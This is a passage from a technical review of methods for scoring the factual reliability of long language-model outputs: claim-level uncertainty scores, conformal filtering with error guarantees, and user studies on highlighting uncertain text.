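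Over six models, IUQ raised the average AUROC from 0.83 for support alone to 0.86 on biographies, and from 0.72 to 0.74 on LongFact. For four of the models, they also tested different ways of carrying doubt forward:

| Score | Biographies | LongFact |
|---|---|---|
| Support alone | 0.825 | 0.717 |
| With questions, nothing carried forward | 0.849 | 0.733 |
| With questions, exponential decay | 0.856 | 0.738 |
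| With questions, doubt adds up without decay | 0.812 | 0.727 |

Most of the improvement comes from asking the questions, and carrying doubt forward adds less than 0.01. Without decay, the method does worse than support alone on biographies, probably because every claim late in a text then looks doubtful.

In another test, Fan and colleagues compared the answers with later claims instead of earlier ones. The gain over support alone fell to a little under half its usual size, which they take as evidence that the earlier context matters. But the reversed version also leaves out the usual comparison between the answers and the claim itself, and that alone could explain the smaller gain.

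The published confidence intervals for the correlations between confidence and correctness are as wide as one would expect if thousands of claims were independent. The claims come from only 100 subjects, so the intervals are probably too narrow. IUQ also uses about 47% more tokens than the graph method described earlier, or about 80% more without the tokens spent labelling claims for the test, which a user wouldn't need to do.

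### AGSC: grouping before averaging

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, address a different problem. A long answer covers several themes, and a few sentences on a side issue might distort its overall score. Their method, which also appeared in April 2026, produces one uncertainty for the whole text:

1. An NLI model compares each sentence with other responses to the same prompt.
2. If the result is mostly neutral, the program looks at the difference between the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If it is above 0.1, a language model splits the sentence into claims. Otherwise the program leaves the sentence out.
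3. The program turns the remaining sentences and claims into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and sorts them into themes. A sentence can belong partly to several themes.
4. It averages the uncertainty within each theme and then combines the themes, giving more weight to those with more content.

Let $U(h)$ be the uncertainty of a sentence or claim $h$, and $\gamma_{h,k}$ the degree to which it belongs to theme $k$. For each $h$, these degrees add up to 1. The formulas for the last step are

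$$M_k=\sum_h\gamma_{h,k},\qquad U_k=\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h\gamma_{h,k}\,U(h),\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_k\frac{M_k}{\sum_j M_j}\,U_k$$

Substituting the first two into the third cancels $M_k$. If $H$ is the number of sentences and claims, what remains is

$$U_{\text{final}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j M_j}\sum_h U(h)\sum_k\gamma_{h,k}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_h U(h)$$

This is the ordinary average, so the themes have no effect. Suppose a biography has eight claims about films with an uncertainty of 0.1 each and two about family with 0.8 each. Weighting each theme by its share of the claims gives $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.8=0.24$, and averaging all ten claims also gives 0.24.

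Yet Luo and colleagues report that grouping made a large difference. For GPT-4.1-mini on LongFact, the correlation between uncertainty and factual precision was −0.37 with the themes and −0.20 without them. The printed formulas can't produce this gain, so either the program departs from them or the two versions differed in another way.

The results are good for some models. On biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, the correlation was −0.71, compared with −0.57 for the version of LUQ that scores every claim. For Llama 3 70B it was −0.34, barely stronger than sentence-level LUQ's −0.32. The method took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence, because it splits only some of the neutral ones.

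Leaving out neutral sentences risks ignoring false claims. It works well for a closing remark that a film is a dark exploration of perfection, one of the paper's examples. But an invented award, like the one in the earlier example, would probably be neutral too, with little entailment or contradiction. The program would then drop the false claim from the score, and the text would look more reliable than it is. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may skip false content if the NLI model wrongly labels it neutral. The award would be a harder case because neutral is the correct label.

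### Mean, minimum and the alternatives

The simplest ways to combine scores differ mainly in how much one doubtful claim counts. Here are two invented texts with five claims each:

| Rule | Scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 | Five scores of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Rank-weighted mean | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.80 |

A rank-weighted mean sorts the claims by score and gives some ranks more weight than others. In this version, the lowest score has a weight of 5, the next lowest 4, and so on down to 1.

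Bouchard and colleagues compared these four rules by how strongly the combined score correlated with the factual precision of each text. When claim scores were averaged, direct entailment had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 on biographies, depending on the model. BERTScore, the best overall of the methods that compare whole texts, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.67. It measures how similar two texts are by matching words with similar meanings. The averaged claim scores had clearly higher correlations than BERTScore for the two Gemini models and Llama 4 Maverick, but only 0.01 higher for the two GPT models. Someone who needs only one score for a GPT text could therefore skip splitting it into claims, but BERTScore doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

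On science and geography, the best correlation for each model was only 0.37 to 0.62, and different methods performed best. The best claim score to average for biographies may therefore not be the best for other subjects.

The geometric and rank-weighted means beat the simple mean in about a fifth of the combinations of model and score. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. One likely reason is that a single true but obscure claim with little support then determines the whole text's score.

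The test also favours the mean, because factual precision is itself an average. The minimum is instead meant to show whether a text has at least one serious weak point. A fair test would compare the minimum with a label for whether each text contains any error, but nearly all of these biographies would get the same label.

### Which rule suits which use

An editor can find the reports with the largest share of errors by sorting them by mean claim confidence. The sum of one minus each claim's confidence is better for estimating how much correction work each report needs, because it gives the expected number of errors, which rises with length. Merging overlapping claims first helps keep either score from counting one fact several times.

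For dosage instructions, where a single false claim can cause harm, the minimum score is a more suitable warning. Bouchard and colleagues also suggest it for high-risk uses, despite its weak correlations. Longer texts tend to have lower minimums by chance alone, so more of them will fall below a fixed threshold and be sent for review. If the scores are calibrated, the probability that every claim is correct is at most the minimum and may be lower.

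One can estimate the chance that a text has no errors by labeling a set of similar texts and recording how often those with a given minimum or product of claim scores are error-free. This accounts for dependence between claims without modeling its causes, but it requires checking many texts because each provides only one label. Guarantees for a text from which a program has removed doubtful claims require a separate method.

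The geometric mean is a compromise for texts where one very doubtful claim should count for more than it does in the arithmetic mean. It works poorly if true claims often receive scores near zero, because a single score of zero makes the whole result zero.

None of these rules accounts for which claims depend on which others. In Byrne's biography, the profession is the most useful claim to check first, because the claims about the firm, the tower and the awards all depend on it. Its support of 60% was tied for the highest of the 11 claims, so a list sorted by support, lowest first, would put it near the end. Sorting by the answers to separate questions would put it first, because its faithfulness of 0.17 was the lowest.

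## Can doubtful claims be removed with a guaranteed error rate?

Once every claim has a confidence score, a program can delete the claims that score below a threshold and have a language model rewrite the text from the rest. If the threshold is a guess, nobody knows how many errors will remain. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can set the threshold so that, for instance, nine out of ten filtered texts contain no false claims, but it often deletes many true claims too.

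### Deleting the claims below a threshold

Jiang and colleagues filter the pooled claims from their graph method, here drawn from five responses. A program drops the claims with low scores, and the model turns the rest into one text. Because the pool contains more claims than any single response, the filter can delete many and still leave enough for a text of normal length. In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo on biographies of 180 people, the filtered biographies had up to 18% higher factual precision than ordinary responses with the same number of claims. At a precision of 95%, filtering by closeness kept 70% more true claims than the best competing method.

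When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. By the estimate given earlier, this also deleted more than a third of the true claims, probably including many obscure facts. Readers of the rewritten text can't tell that anything is missing.

At a precision of 0.90, a typical filtered biography still contains about one false claim. These biographies averaged about 22 claims, and about 11 remain after filtering. Someone who needs a text with no errors has to choose the threshold differently.

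### Setting the threshold with labelled answers

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to guarantee how often a method will be wrong, without assumptions about how the model works. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to filtering. The user chooses an error rate $\alpha$, and the filtered answer then has a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ of containing no false claims. The method has four steps:

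1. Collect $n$ answers to the kind of prompts the system will receive, score their claims, and label each claim true or false. Statisticians call these calibration answers, but here they only serve to set a threshold.
2. For each answer $i$, find the lowest threshold $r_i$ that leaves no false claim. If the filter keeps only claims with a confidence above the threshold, $r_i$ is the highest confidence of any false claim in the answer, or 0 if there are none.
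3. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest, and let $\hat q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In every new answer, keep only the claims with a confidence above $\hat q$.

With the uneven scores in the earlier table, the false claim about Madonna's Grammys has a confidence of 0.6, so $r_i$ for that biography is 0.6. This threshold also removes the true claim about her record sales, which has a confidence of 0.4. With the flat scores, any threshold that removes the false claim also removes every other claim.

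With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 10%, the position is $100\times0.9=90$, so $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds. If that value is 0.85, the filter keeps only two claims from the Madonna biography, that she is an American singer and that she was born on August 16, 1958.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let $r_{100}$ be the lowest safe threshold for a new answer. Its value is unknown because nobody has labelled that answer. The proof assumes that the 100 answers are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing all the prompts at random from the same source is enough to satisfy this assumption.

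If there are no ties, $r_{100}$ is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 thresholds. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 of the calibration thresholds are below it, so it can't be higher than the 90th smallest of them, $\hat q$. If its rank is 91 or higher, it is above $\hat q$. Therefore

$$P(\text{no false claim remains})=P(r_{100}\le\hat q)=\frac{90}{100}$$

The first equality holds because no false claim in the new answer has a confidence above $r_{100}$, so the filter deletes every false claim if $r_{100}\le\hat q$. Ties can only raise the probability.

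The proof holds no matter how the claims within an answer depend on one another, because the method reduces each answer to a single number before comparing answers. The 11 wrong claims in the false biography of Rory Byrne, for example, would produce only one threshold. But dependence between answers can invalidate the proof. For example, 99 biographies of only ten people would be a poor basis for a guarantee about an 11th person.

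The proof also doesn't require accurate scores. Random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but the filter would have to delete far more claims. The number of calibration answers limits how strict the guarantee can be. An error rate of 10% requires at least nine answers, and a rate of 1% requires at least 99.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over prompts. Suppose 80% of the prompts are about famous people and 20% are about obscure people. The filter could leave 99% of the first group's biographies free of errors but only 54% of the second group's, and the average would still be 90%. If users later ask about obscure people more often, the average will fall below 90%.

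The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration answers. For one fixed set of 99 answers, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of error-free answers averaged close to the target but had a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because the test halves were so small.

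The guarantee depends on accurate labels. If the labeller overlooks false claims, the threshold will be too low. If the labeller marks true claims as false, the filter can become needlessly strict, because a single such claim with a high score raises the threshold for its whole answer. If a labeller wrongly rejects 2% of true claims at random, about 40% of answers with 25 true claims will have at least one such mistake. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their answers by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows an NLI model to label the claims, in which case the guarantee applies only to correctness as labelled by that model.

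An almost empty answer also satisfies the guarantee. GPT-4 wrote a biography of Luis Guillermo Rivera, a Colombian high jumper, that included his birth date, a championship title and his personal best. Filtering left only a statement that the model was uncertain and a suggestion to use a search engine. Such answers can make the guarantee understate the error rate among the rest. If 30 out of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain an error, the overall error rate is 10%, but one in seven of the answers that make any claims contains an error.

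The proof covers the list of claims, not the text a language model writes from it. Mohri and Hashimoto assume that this step neither adds nor removes claims. They suggest showing the list beside the text so that users can compare them.

### How many claims survive?

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts of each of three kinds: biographies, questions that people had typed into Google, and mathematics problems. They scored each claim by how many of five further responses supported it, and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. The figures are approximate:

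| Task | Error-free answers before filtering | Error-free answers after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Google questions | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

The biographies lose the most claims because nearly three quarters of them had at least one error before filtering. These results are for a model from 2023. A newer model with fewer errors would probably lose fewer claims, as long as its remaining errors didn't have high confidence, because one confident false claim in each of many answers is enough to raise the threshold.

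Better scores therefore let the filter keep more claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) had a program learn the combination of four scores that kept the most claims while still satisfying the guarantee. On GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to medical questions, with an error rate of 10%, the combination kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% for agreement among sampled responses alone. Even with the combination, the filter deleted most claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) also concludes that the usefulness of filtering answers based on retrieved documents depends critically on the scores.

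The problem is worse when the target is strict and few answers are labelled. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets targets of 90% and 95% in a test with 60 questions. If half of those questions are used to set the threshold, the threshold for the 95% target is the highest of 30 values, so one unlucky answer determines how much the filter deletes from all the others. This guarantee also covers whether the sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true.

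### Weaker guarantees that keep more text

Mohri and Hashimoto also tried allowing some errors, by guaranteeing only that at least 70% of the remaining claims in a biography are true, but found that this saved little text from removal.

*IntroConformal* (2026), a method for image descriptions, limits the expected share of false claims among those that remain. Here too, an empty description counts as having no errors. With a limit of 10%, every description could have one false claim in ten, so none would be free of errors. This may be acceptable for a rough description, but someone following dosage instructions needs the stricter guarantee.

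Cherian and colleagues instead vary the guaranteed probability from prompt to prompt. For example, when asked how often a shingles vaccine is required, GPT-3.5-turbo gave a short answer about ages and doses. A 90% guarantee required deleting nearly all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost everything. Their program learns from separate data which level will probably preserve at least 70% of an answer's claims, and reports that level to the user.

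The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates well. When the program reported about 60%, for example, about 60% of the answers had no unsupported claims. A reader can see how weak the guarantee is, but a 63% guarantee on medical advice leaves a chance of more than one in three that at least one claim is wrong. A claim counted as wrong if GPT-3.5-turbo judged that a reference answer didn't support it. Language models had written many of those references, so some of the rejected claims may well have been true.

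### Guarantees for particular prompts and groups

To deal with the problem of averages, Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold $\hat q$ with a function $g(x)$ of the prompt's features $x$, such as its topic or how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. They fit the function by quantile regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i \ell_\alpha\big(r_i-g(x_i)\big),\qquad \ell_\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,u & u\ge 0\\ \alpha\,|u| & u<0\end{cases}$$

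With an error rate of 10%, setting the threshold too low is penalized nine times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount. If $g$ is constant, the best choice is therefore roughly the 90th percentile of the $r_i$, as before, but if $g$ can vary, each group gets its own threshold. To preserve the guarantee, the program includes the new answer in the fit and tries possible values for its unknown $r$. The error rate then holds within every group the user listed in advance.

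On 8,516 biographies by GPT-3.5-turbo, the single threshold gave different error rates for popular and obscure people. The adaptive threshold met the target for both groups by keeping more claims about the popular people and fewer about the obscure ones. The scores predicted truth poorly in this test, so Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per biography to keep a reasonable amount of text.

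Groups can also overlap, since one person may be a woman, a politician and a Canadian. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) used biographies of 8,541 people written by two small models, and formed 77 groups from such attributes and pairs of them. One of their methods starts with a single threshold and finds the group whose error rate is furthest from the target, taking group size into account. It then resets the threshold for that group and repeats until the results stop improving.

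With a single threshold, the overall share of error-free biographies was almost exactly on target. Within groups, however, the share differed from the target by up to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the target and the score. Methods that used the group information reduced these deviations for both models and every score tested.

The same problem affects claim scores read as probabilities. After one score for Llama 2 7B was calibrated in the standard way, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about 1.5 percentage points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Including the groups in the calibration reduced the worst gap to about 8 points. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, because the worst of 77 groups is likely to be small. The method also requires knowing which groups a prompt belongs to. Liu and Wu took the groups from Wikidata, which has no entry for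 many of the people whose biographies are most likely to be wrong.

### Keeping the premises of a claim

Deleting one claim can remove information that another depends on. In GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar, he had polio as a child and took up sport despite this. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the claim about polio, but the rewritten text still says that he pursued his passion "despite his condition".

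A missing premise matters more in reasoning. Suppose a report gives a company's sales for 2024 with a confidence of 0.5 and for 2025 with 0.9, and concludes with a confidence of 0.8 that sales doubled. Removing claims with confidence below 0.7 deletes the 2024 figure but keeps the conclusion, which readers can then no longer check.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, a 2025 paper by Rubin-Toles and colleagues, addresses this with a graph of which claims follow from which. According to the summary in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), the filter considers only sets of claims that include every member's premises. In the sales example, it would have to keep all three claims or drop both the 2024 figure and the conclusion. The guarantee carries over because each calibration answer still produces one threshold, now the one at which the remaining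 claims are both true and properly supported. However, the method requires someone to know the real dependencies, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* notes that this information may not be available in practice.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples whole answers from the model, restricted to a region of high confidence, instead of editing answers afterward. The paper argues that filtered answers are often incomplete and that a model rewriting them can introduce new false claims. Sampling whole answers makes the text complete and coherent from the start, although it can still leave out a detail that the reader wanted.

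### Replacing a claim with a vaguer one

The proof by Mohri and Hashimoto doesn't require deletion. It works for any series of increasingly cautious answers that ends with no claim at all, so a program could also make a doubtful claim less specific. Here is an invented series for the claim about Madonna's Grammys:

| Version | Confidence |
|---|---|
| She has won 20 Grammys | 0.40 |
| She has won more than five Grammys | 0.85 |
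| She has won a Grammy | 0.97 |
| No claim | – |

Each version entails the next, so later versions are at least as likely to be true. With a threshold of 0.8, deletion would remove any mention of the Grammys from the biography, while replacement would leave the true claim that she has won more than five. With a threshold of 0.9, replacement would leave only the claim that she has won one.

Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one keeps more information than removing it, but takes more work. A language model has to write the vaguer versions, something has to check that each version entails the next, and every version needs a score. Once a person labels a version true, the vaguer ones don't need labels, because they must be true as well. The reader's loss is also harder to measure, because counting the surviving claims would show no loss when a more specific claim is replaced with "She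 has won a Grammy".

Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments used only deletion, so they don't show how much more text could be kept by replacing doubtful claims with less specific ones. Models trained to drop or soften doubtful claims make similar choices, but without a guaranteed error rate. Replacement probably works best for dates, numbers and places, where a rough version is often true and still useful. Calling Byrne a designer instead of an architect would also turn a false claim into a true one. But if the model has invented an award, "he has won an award" is no better supported than the original, so deletion is safer.

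## Does highlighting uncertain passages help readers?

A program can mark doubtful claims instead of deleting them, so that readers can decide what to check. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the marks are and on what readers do with the unmarked text.

### From a score to a mark

To place the marks, a program matches each claim to the words it came from. Fadeeva and colleagues leave a word unmarked if a reliable and an unreliable claim share it, which can hide an error. Suppose a text states that a singer "won a Grammy and an Emmy in 1999", and the only unreliable claim is that she won the Grammy in 1999. The claims that she won a Grammy and that she won an Emmy in 1999 are both reliable, and together they contain every word of the unreliable claim, so nothing is marked.

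The next choice is the score above which to highlight text. Fadeeva and colleagues set this threshold using separate labelled examples. Another option is to fix the amount of highlighted text, since readers have limited time. Obeso and colleagues instead use a deeper yellow for higher scores and no colour below 0.4.

Uncertain passages can be marked with colours, numbers or words. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) compared six designs in a study of 104 employees of a large technology company. The designs coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, coloured only the low-scoring parts, or printed the scores as numbers, and each style was applied either by word or by phrase. Every participant saw the same human-written answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong, next to a Wikipedia paragraph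 with the correct facts.

Participants rated how easy the answer was to check on a seven-point scale. Plain text averaged 4.3, the four designs with coloured backgrounds averaged 4.5 to 4.9, and the two with numbers averaged 4.3 and 4.4. Three of the coloured designs scored significantly higher than plain text, but the six designs didn't differ significantly from one another. About half the participants preferred marks on phrases, and a quarter preferred marks on single words. These are opinions about one answer, and the study didn't test whether the designs helped anyone find more errors.

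People interpret confidence percentages differently. In eight interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people read a chatbot's percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others read it as the share of the answer that was correct, or the share that came from its source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people also interpret wording such as "very confident" very differently, so words aren't clearly better than numbers.

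### What marked and unmarked text means

Suppose a text has 100 claims, 10 of them false. A detector finds 70% of the errors and wrongly marks 10% of the true claims, roughly the rates of the best detector of Obeso and colleagues. It marks 7 false claims and 9 true ones, and leaves 3 errors unmarked. The table also shows what the same detector does with a better text and a worse one:

| False claims in 100 | Marked and false | Marked but true | Unmarked but false | Share of marked claims that are false | Share of unmarked claims that are false |
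|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 21 | 7 | 9 | 75% | 12.5% |

With 10 false claims, seven of the 16 marked claims are false. A marked claim is therefore still more likely to be true than false, so the mark alone is a poor reason to reject it. Marks do help readers choose which claims to check, because checking 16 claims at random would uncover only between one and two errors on average.

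How likely a marked or unmarked claim is to be false also depends on the quality of the text. An unmarked claim in the worst text is as likely to be false as a marked claim in the best one. As models make fewer errors, most marks from a detector with fixed error rates will be false alarms, and readers may start to ignore them.

Unmarked text has not been checked, though readers may reasonably assume that it has. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a detector of uncertain spans, warns about this assumption and advises against designs that encourage it. Green highlighting seems to encourage it. The warning matters most for methods based on agreement between samples, because the errors they leave unmarked are often those the model repeats in every sample.

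### Do readers find more errors?

The clearest positive result comes from a shopping task in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023). In the task, 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to find which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw measurements coloured red if their token probability was at most 50% and green otherwise, and a third saw only the red marks.

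The first two comparisons were easy, and all three groups did well. In the third, the tool often gave a wrong figure for cargo space, with low confidence. Only 26% of people who saw unmarked answers chose the right car, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The marks helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 without them.

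The conditions were unusually favourable to highlighting. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a case where the model had low confidence in the claim it got wrong. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every question after the first, so people could correct the error just by asking again. In ordinary use, the model might repeat the error. Even in these favourable conditions, more than four in ten people who saw marks chose the wrong car.

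Highlighting improbable tokens did not help programmers in one study. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, and ten minutes to fix the errors in each. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with improbable tokens highlighted, and once with highlights on the tokens most likely to need editing. To identify the tokens likely to need editing, the researchers first had six other programmers correct each program, then selected the tokens that at least four of them changed. The two kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of code.

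| Result | No marks | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Minutes per program | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Marked tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| The same tokens left unchanged by programmers without marks | – | 77% | 54% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. But marking the likely edits clearly changed what people edited, while marking improbable tokens hardly did. Improbable tokens were often correct, such as the name of a new variable, where many names would work. The likely edits came from people who had already solved the same problems, so they are closer to an ideal than to what a detector could produce for a new text.

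Neither study used long prose, but *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did. Its texts were biographies and explanations of historical events and scientific topics, written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The 18 participants had to prepare a text for a teammate and could check only five items. In one condition, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. In the other, U-Lens marked specific words, phrases and relations between facts, ranked them by how doubtful they were, explained what might be wrong and suggested how to check it.

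Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items without errors when they had sentence labels, and 0.13 when they had U-Lens. Their verdicts after checking were correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with labels, a difference that could be due to chance. If verdicts were equally accurate for true and false items, participants correctly identified about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2.0 with labels. Most of that gain comes from checking more items that contained errors.

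Every participant saw some kind of mark, so the study can't show that marks are better than no marks. It also can't show which part of U-Lens helped, since participants got the ranking, the smaller units and the explanations together. But the ranking probably mattered a great deal, because 16 of the 18 participants used the ranking, scores or highlights to decide where to look first.

### Do readers still accept what is correct?

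Readers who distrust every marked passage will avoid more errors but also reject true claims. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of answers made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more correct ones. In the car experiment, the marks did little harm. When the tool's answers were mostly right, people with marks asked somewhat more follow-up questions (5 of 24, compared with 2 of 19) and still chose well. But they could check an answer in seconds, which readers of a specialist report usually can't do.

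Marks that suggest reliability can make readers trust wrong answers. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on. The highlights helped people with limited time recognise correct answers, but also tended to convince them that wrong answers were right.

Even an accurate confidence score may not help readers judge a particular claim. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which scores made people's trust more appropriate but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores. Similarly, a reader facing 16 marked claims, seven of them false, can't tell from the marks which ones are false, so they need evidence about each claim as well.

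Links to sources can provide that evidence. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. But links can also mislead people who don't open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in an experiment that links raised trust in AI search answers as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid.

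### Time and stated trust

Good marks can save time. Participants needed 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with sentence labels, although they made the same number of checks. Programmers were about a minute faster when likely edits were marked than when improbable tokens were. The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the difference, since 44% of programmers ran out of time with likely edits and 70% in each of the other conditions. But in the car experiment, people took somewhat longer with marks because they asked more questions. The extra time was useful, so a shorter reading time isn't necessarily an improvement.

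Stated trust is even harder to interpret, and the studies disagree about how it changes. In Do and colleagues' study, all six designs raised trust in the system, from 2.6 to between 3.2 and 3.6 out of 7. Li and Aral showed AI search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines to a representative sample of 4,927 Americans. Colouring the text by confidence made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence was high or low.

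Do and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the system, while Li and Aral asked about trust in the information itself. In the study by Do and colleagues, the system had correctly flagged errors that most participants had apparently already noticed. The 17 people who had first rated the answer as fairly accurate trusted the system less once they saw the marks. In Li and Aral's study, even a green mark may remind people that an AI answer can be wrong. A change in trust does not show, in either study, that readers judged individual claims better. In the car experiment, marks doubled the share of correct choices without significantly changing how reliable people thought the tool was.

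Showing a single confidence level with a whole answer also seems to have a weak effect on opinions. Warren and colleagues tested labels, percentages, cautious wording and other designs with 5,151 people. The designs had a small effect on how people saw the chatbot, but it disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

### Do marks draw attention away from other errors?

Several of Mei's participants thought highlighting uncertain passages helped. One admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully, and another would never have checked an error in an unmarked sentence, but a third spent extra time looking for problems that U-Lens might have missed. The study didn't measure how many unmarked errors people overlooked.

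In the programming study, there is no sign that marking likely edits discouraged people from editing the rest of the code. Programmers left 87% of the unmarked tokens unchanged when likely edits were marked, compared with 79% of all tokens when nothing was marked. But the 79% includes the tokens that would have been marked, which people often changed even without marks. The published rates imply that, excluding those tokens, about 87% stayed unchanged in that condition too. However, the programmers could run tests that exposed remaining errors, and readers of prose have no such tests.

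In one program, the only marked token was an unnecessary "0". Deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the code still failed in one special case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the mark left that fault in, compared with two of the 11 who saw no marks. These numbers are far too small to show whether the mark made a difference.

Neglecting unmarked text matters more for people who would otherwise read carefully. In the example with 10 false claims, a person who checks only the marked text can find at most seven errors. That is a large improvement for someone who would have found three or four without help. A professional fact-checker who would have found nine would do worse by relying on the marks, and should probably read the text before switching them on.

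### Marks in products

There is less evidence about marks in everyday use. By 2023, OpenAI's online playground for developers could colour tokens by their probability, the kind of mark that didn't help the programmers. Li and Aral call confidence highlighting a common design, but they collected search results to measure how often Google gave AI answers, not how people used marks. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most reported checking answers at least sometimes. They mainly searched elsewhere or looked at the sources, and relied less on confidence information from the AI.

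The experiments used prototypes or mock-ups, mostly in a single session, so they can't show whether people get used to marks and start to ignore them. One programmer started ignoring the marks on improbable tokens within an hour, dismissing them as noise. A company could test for this by leaving the marks off a random share of texts over several months and counting the errors left in the final versions, in both marked and unmarked passages.
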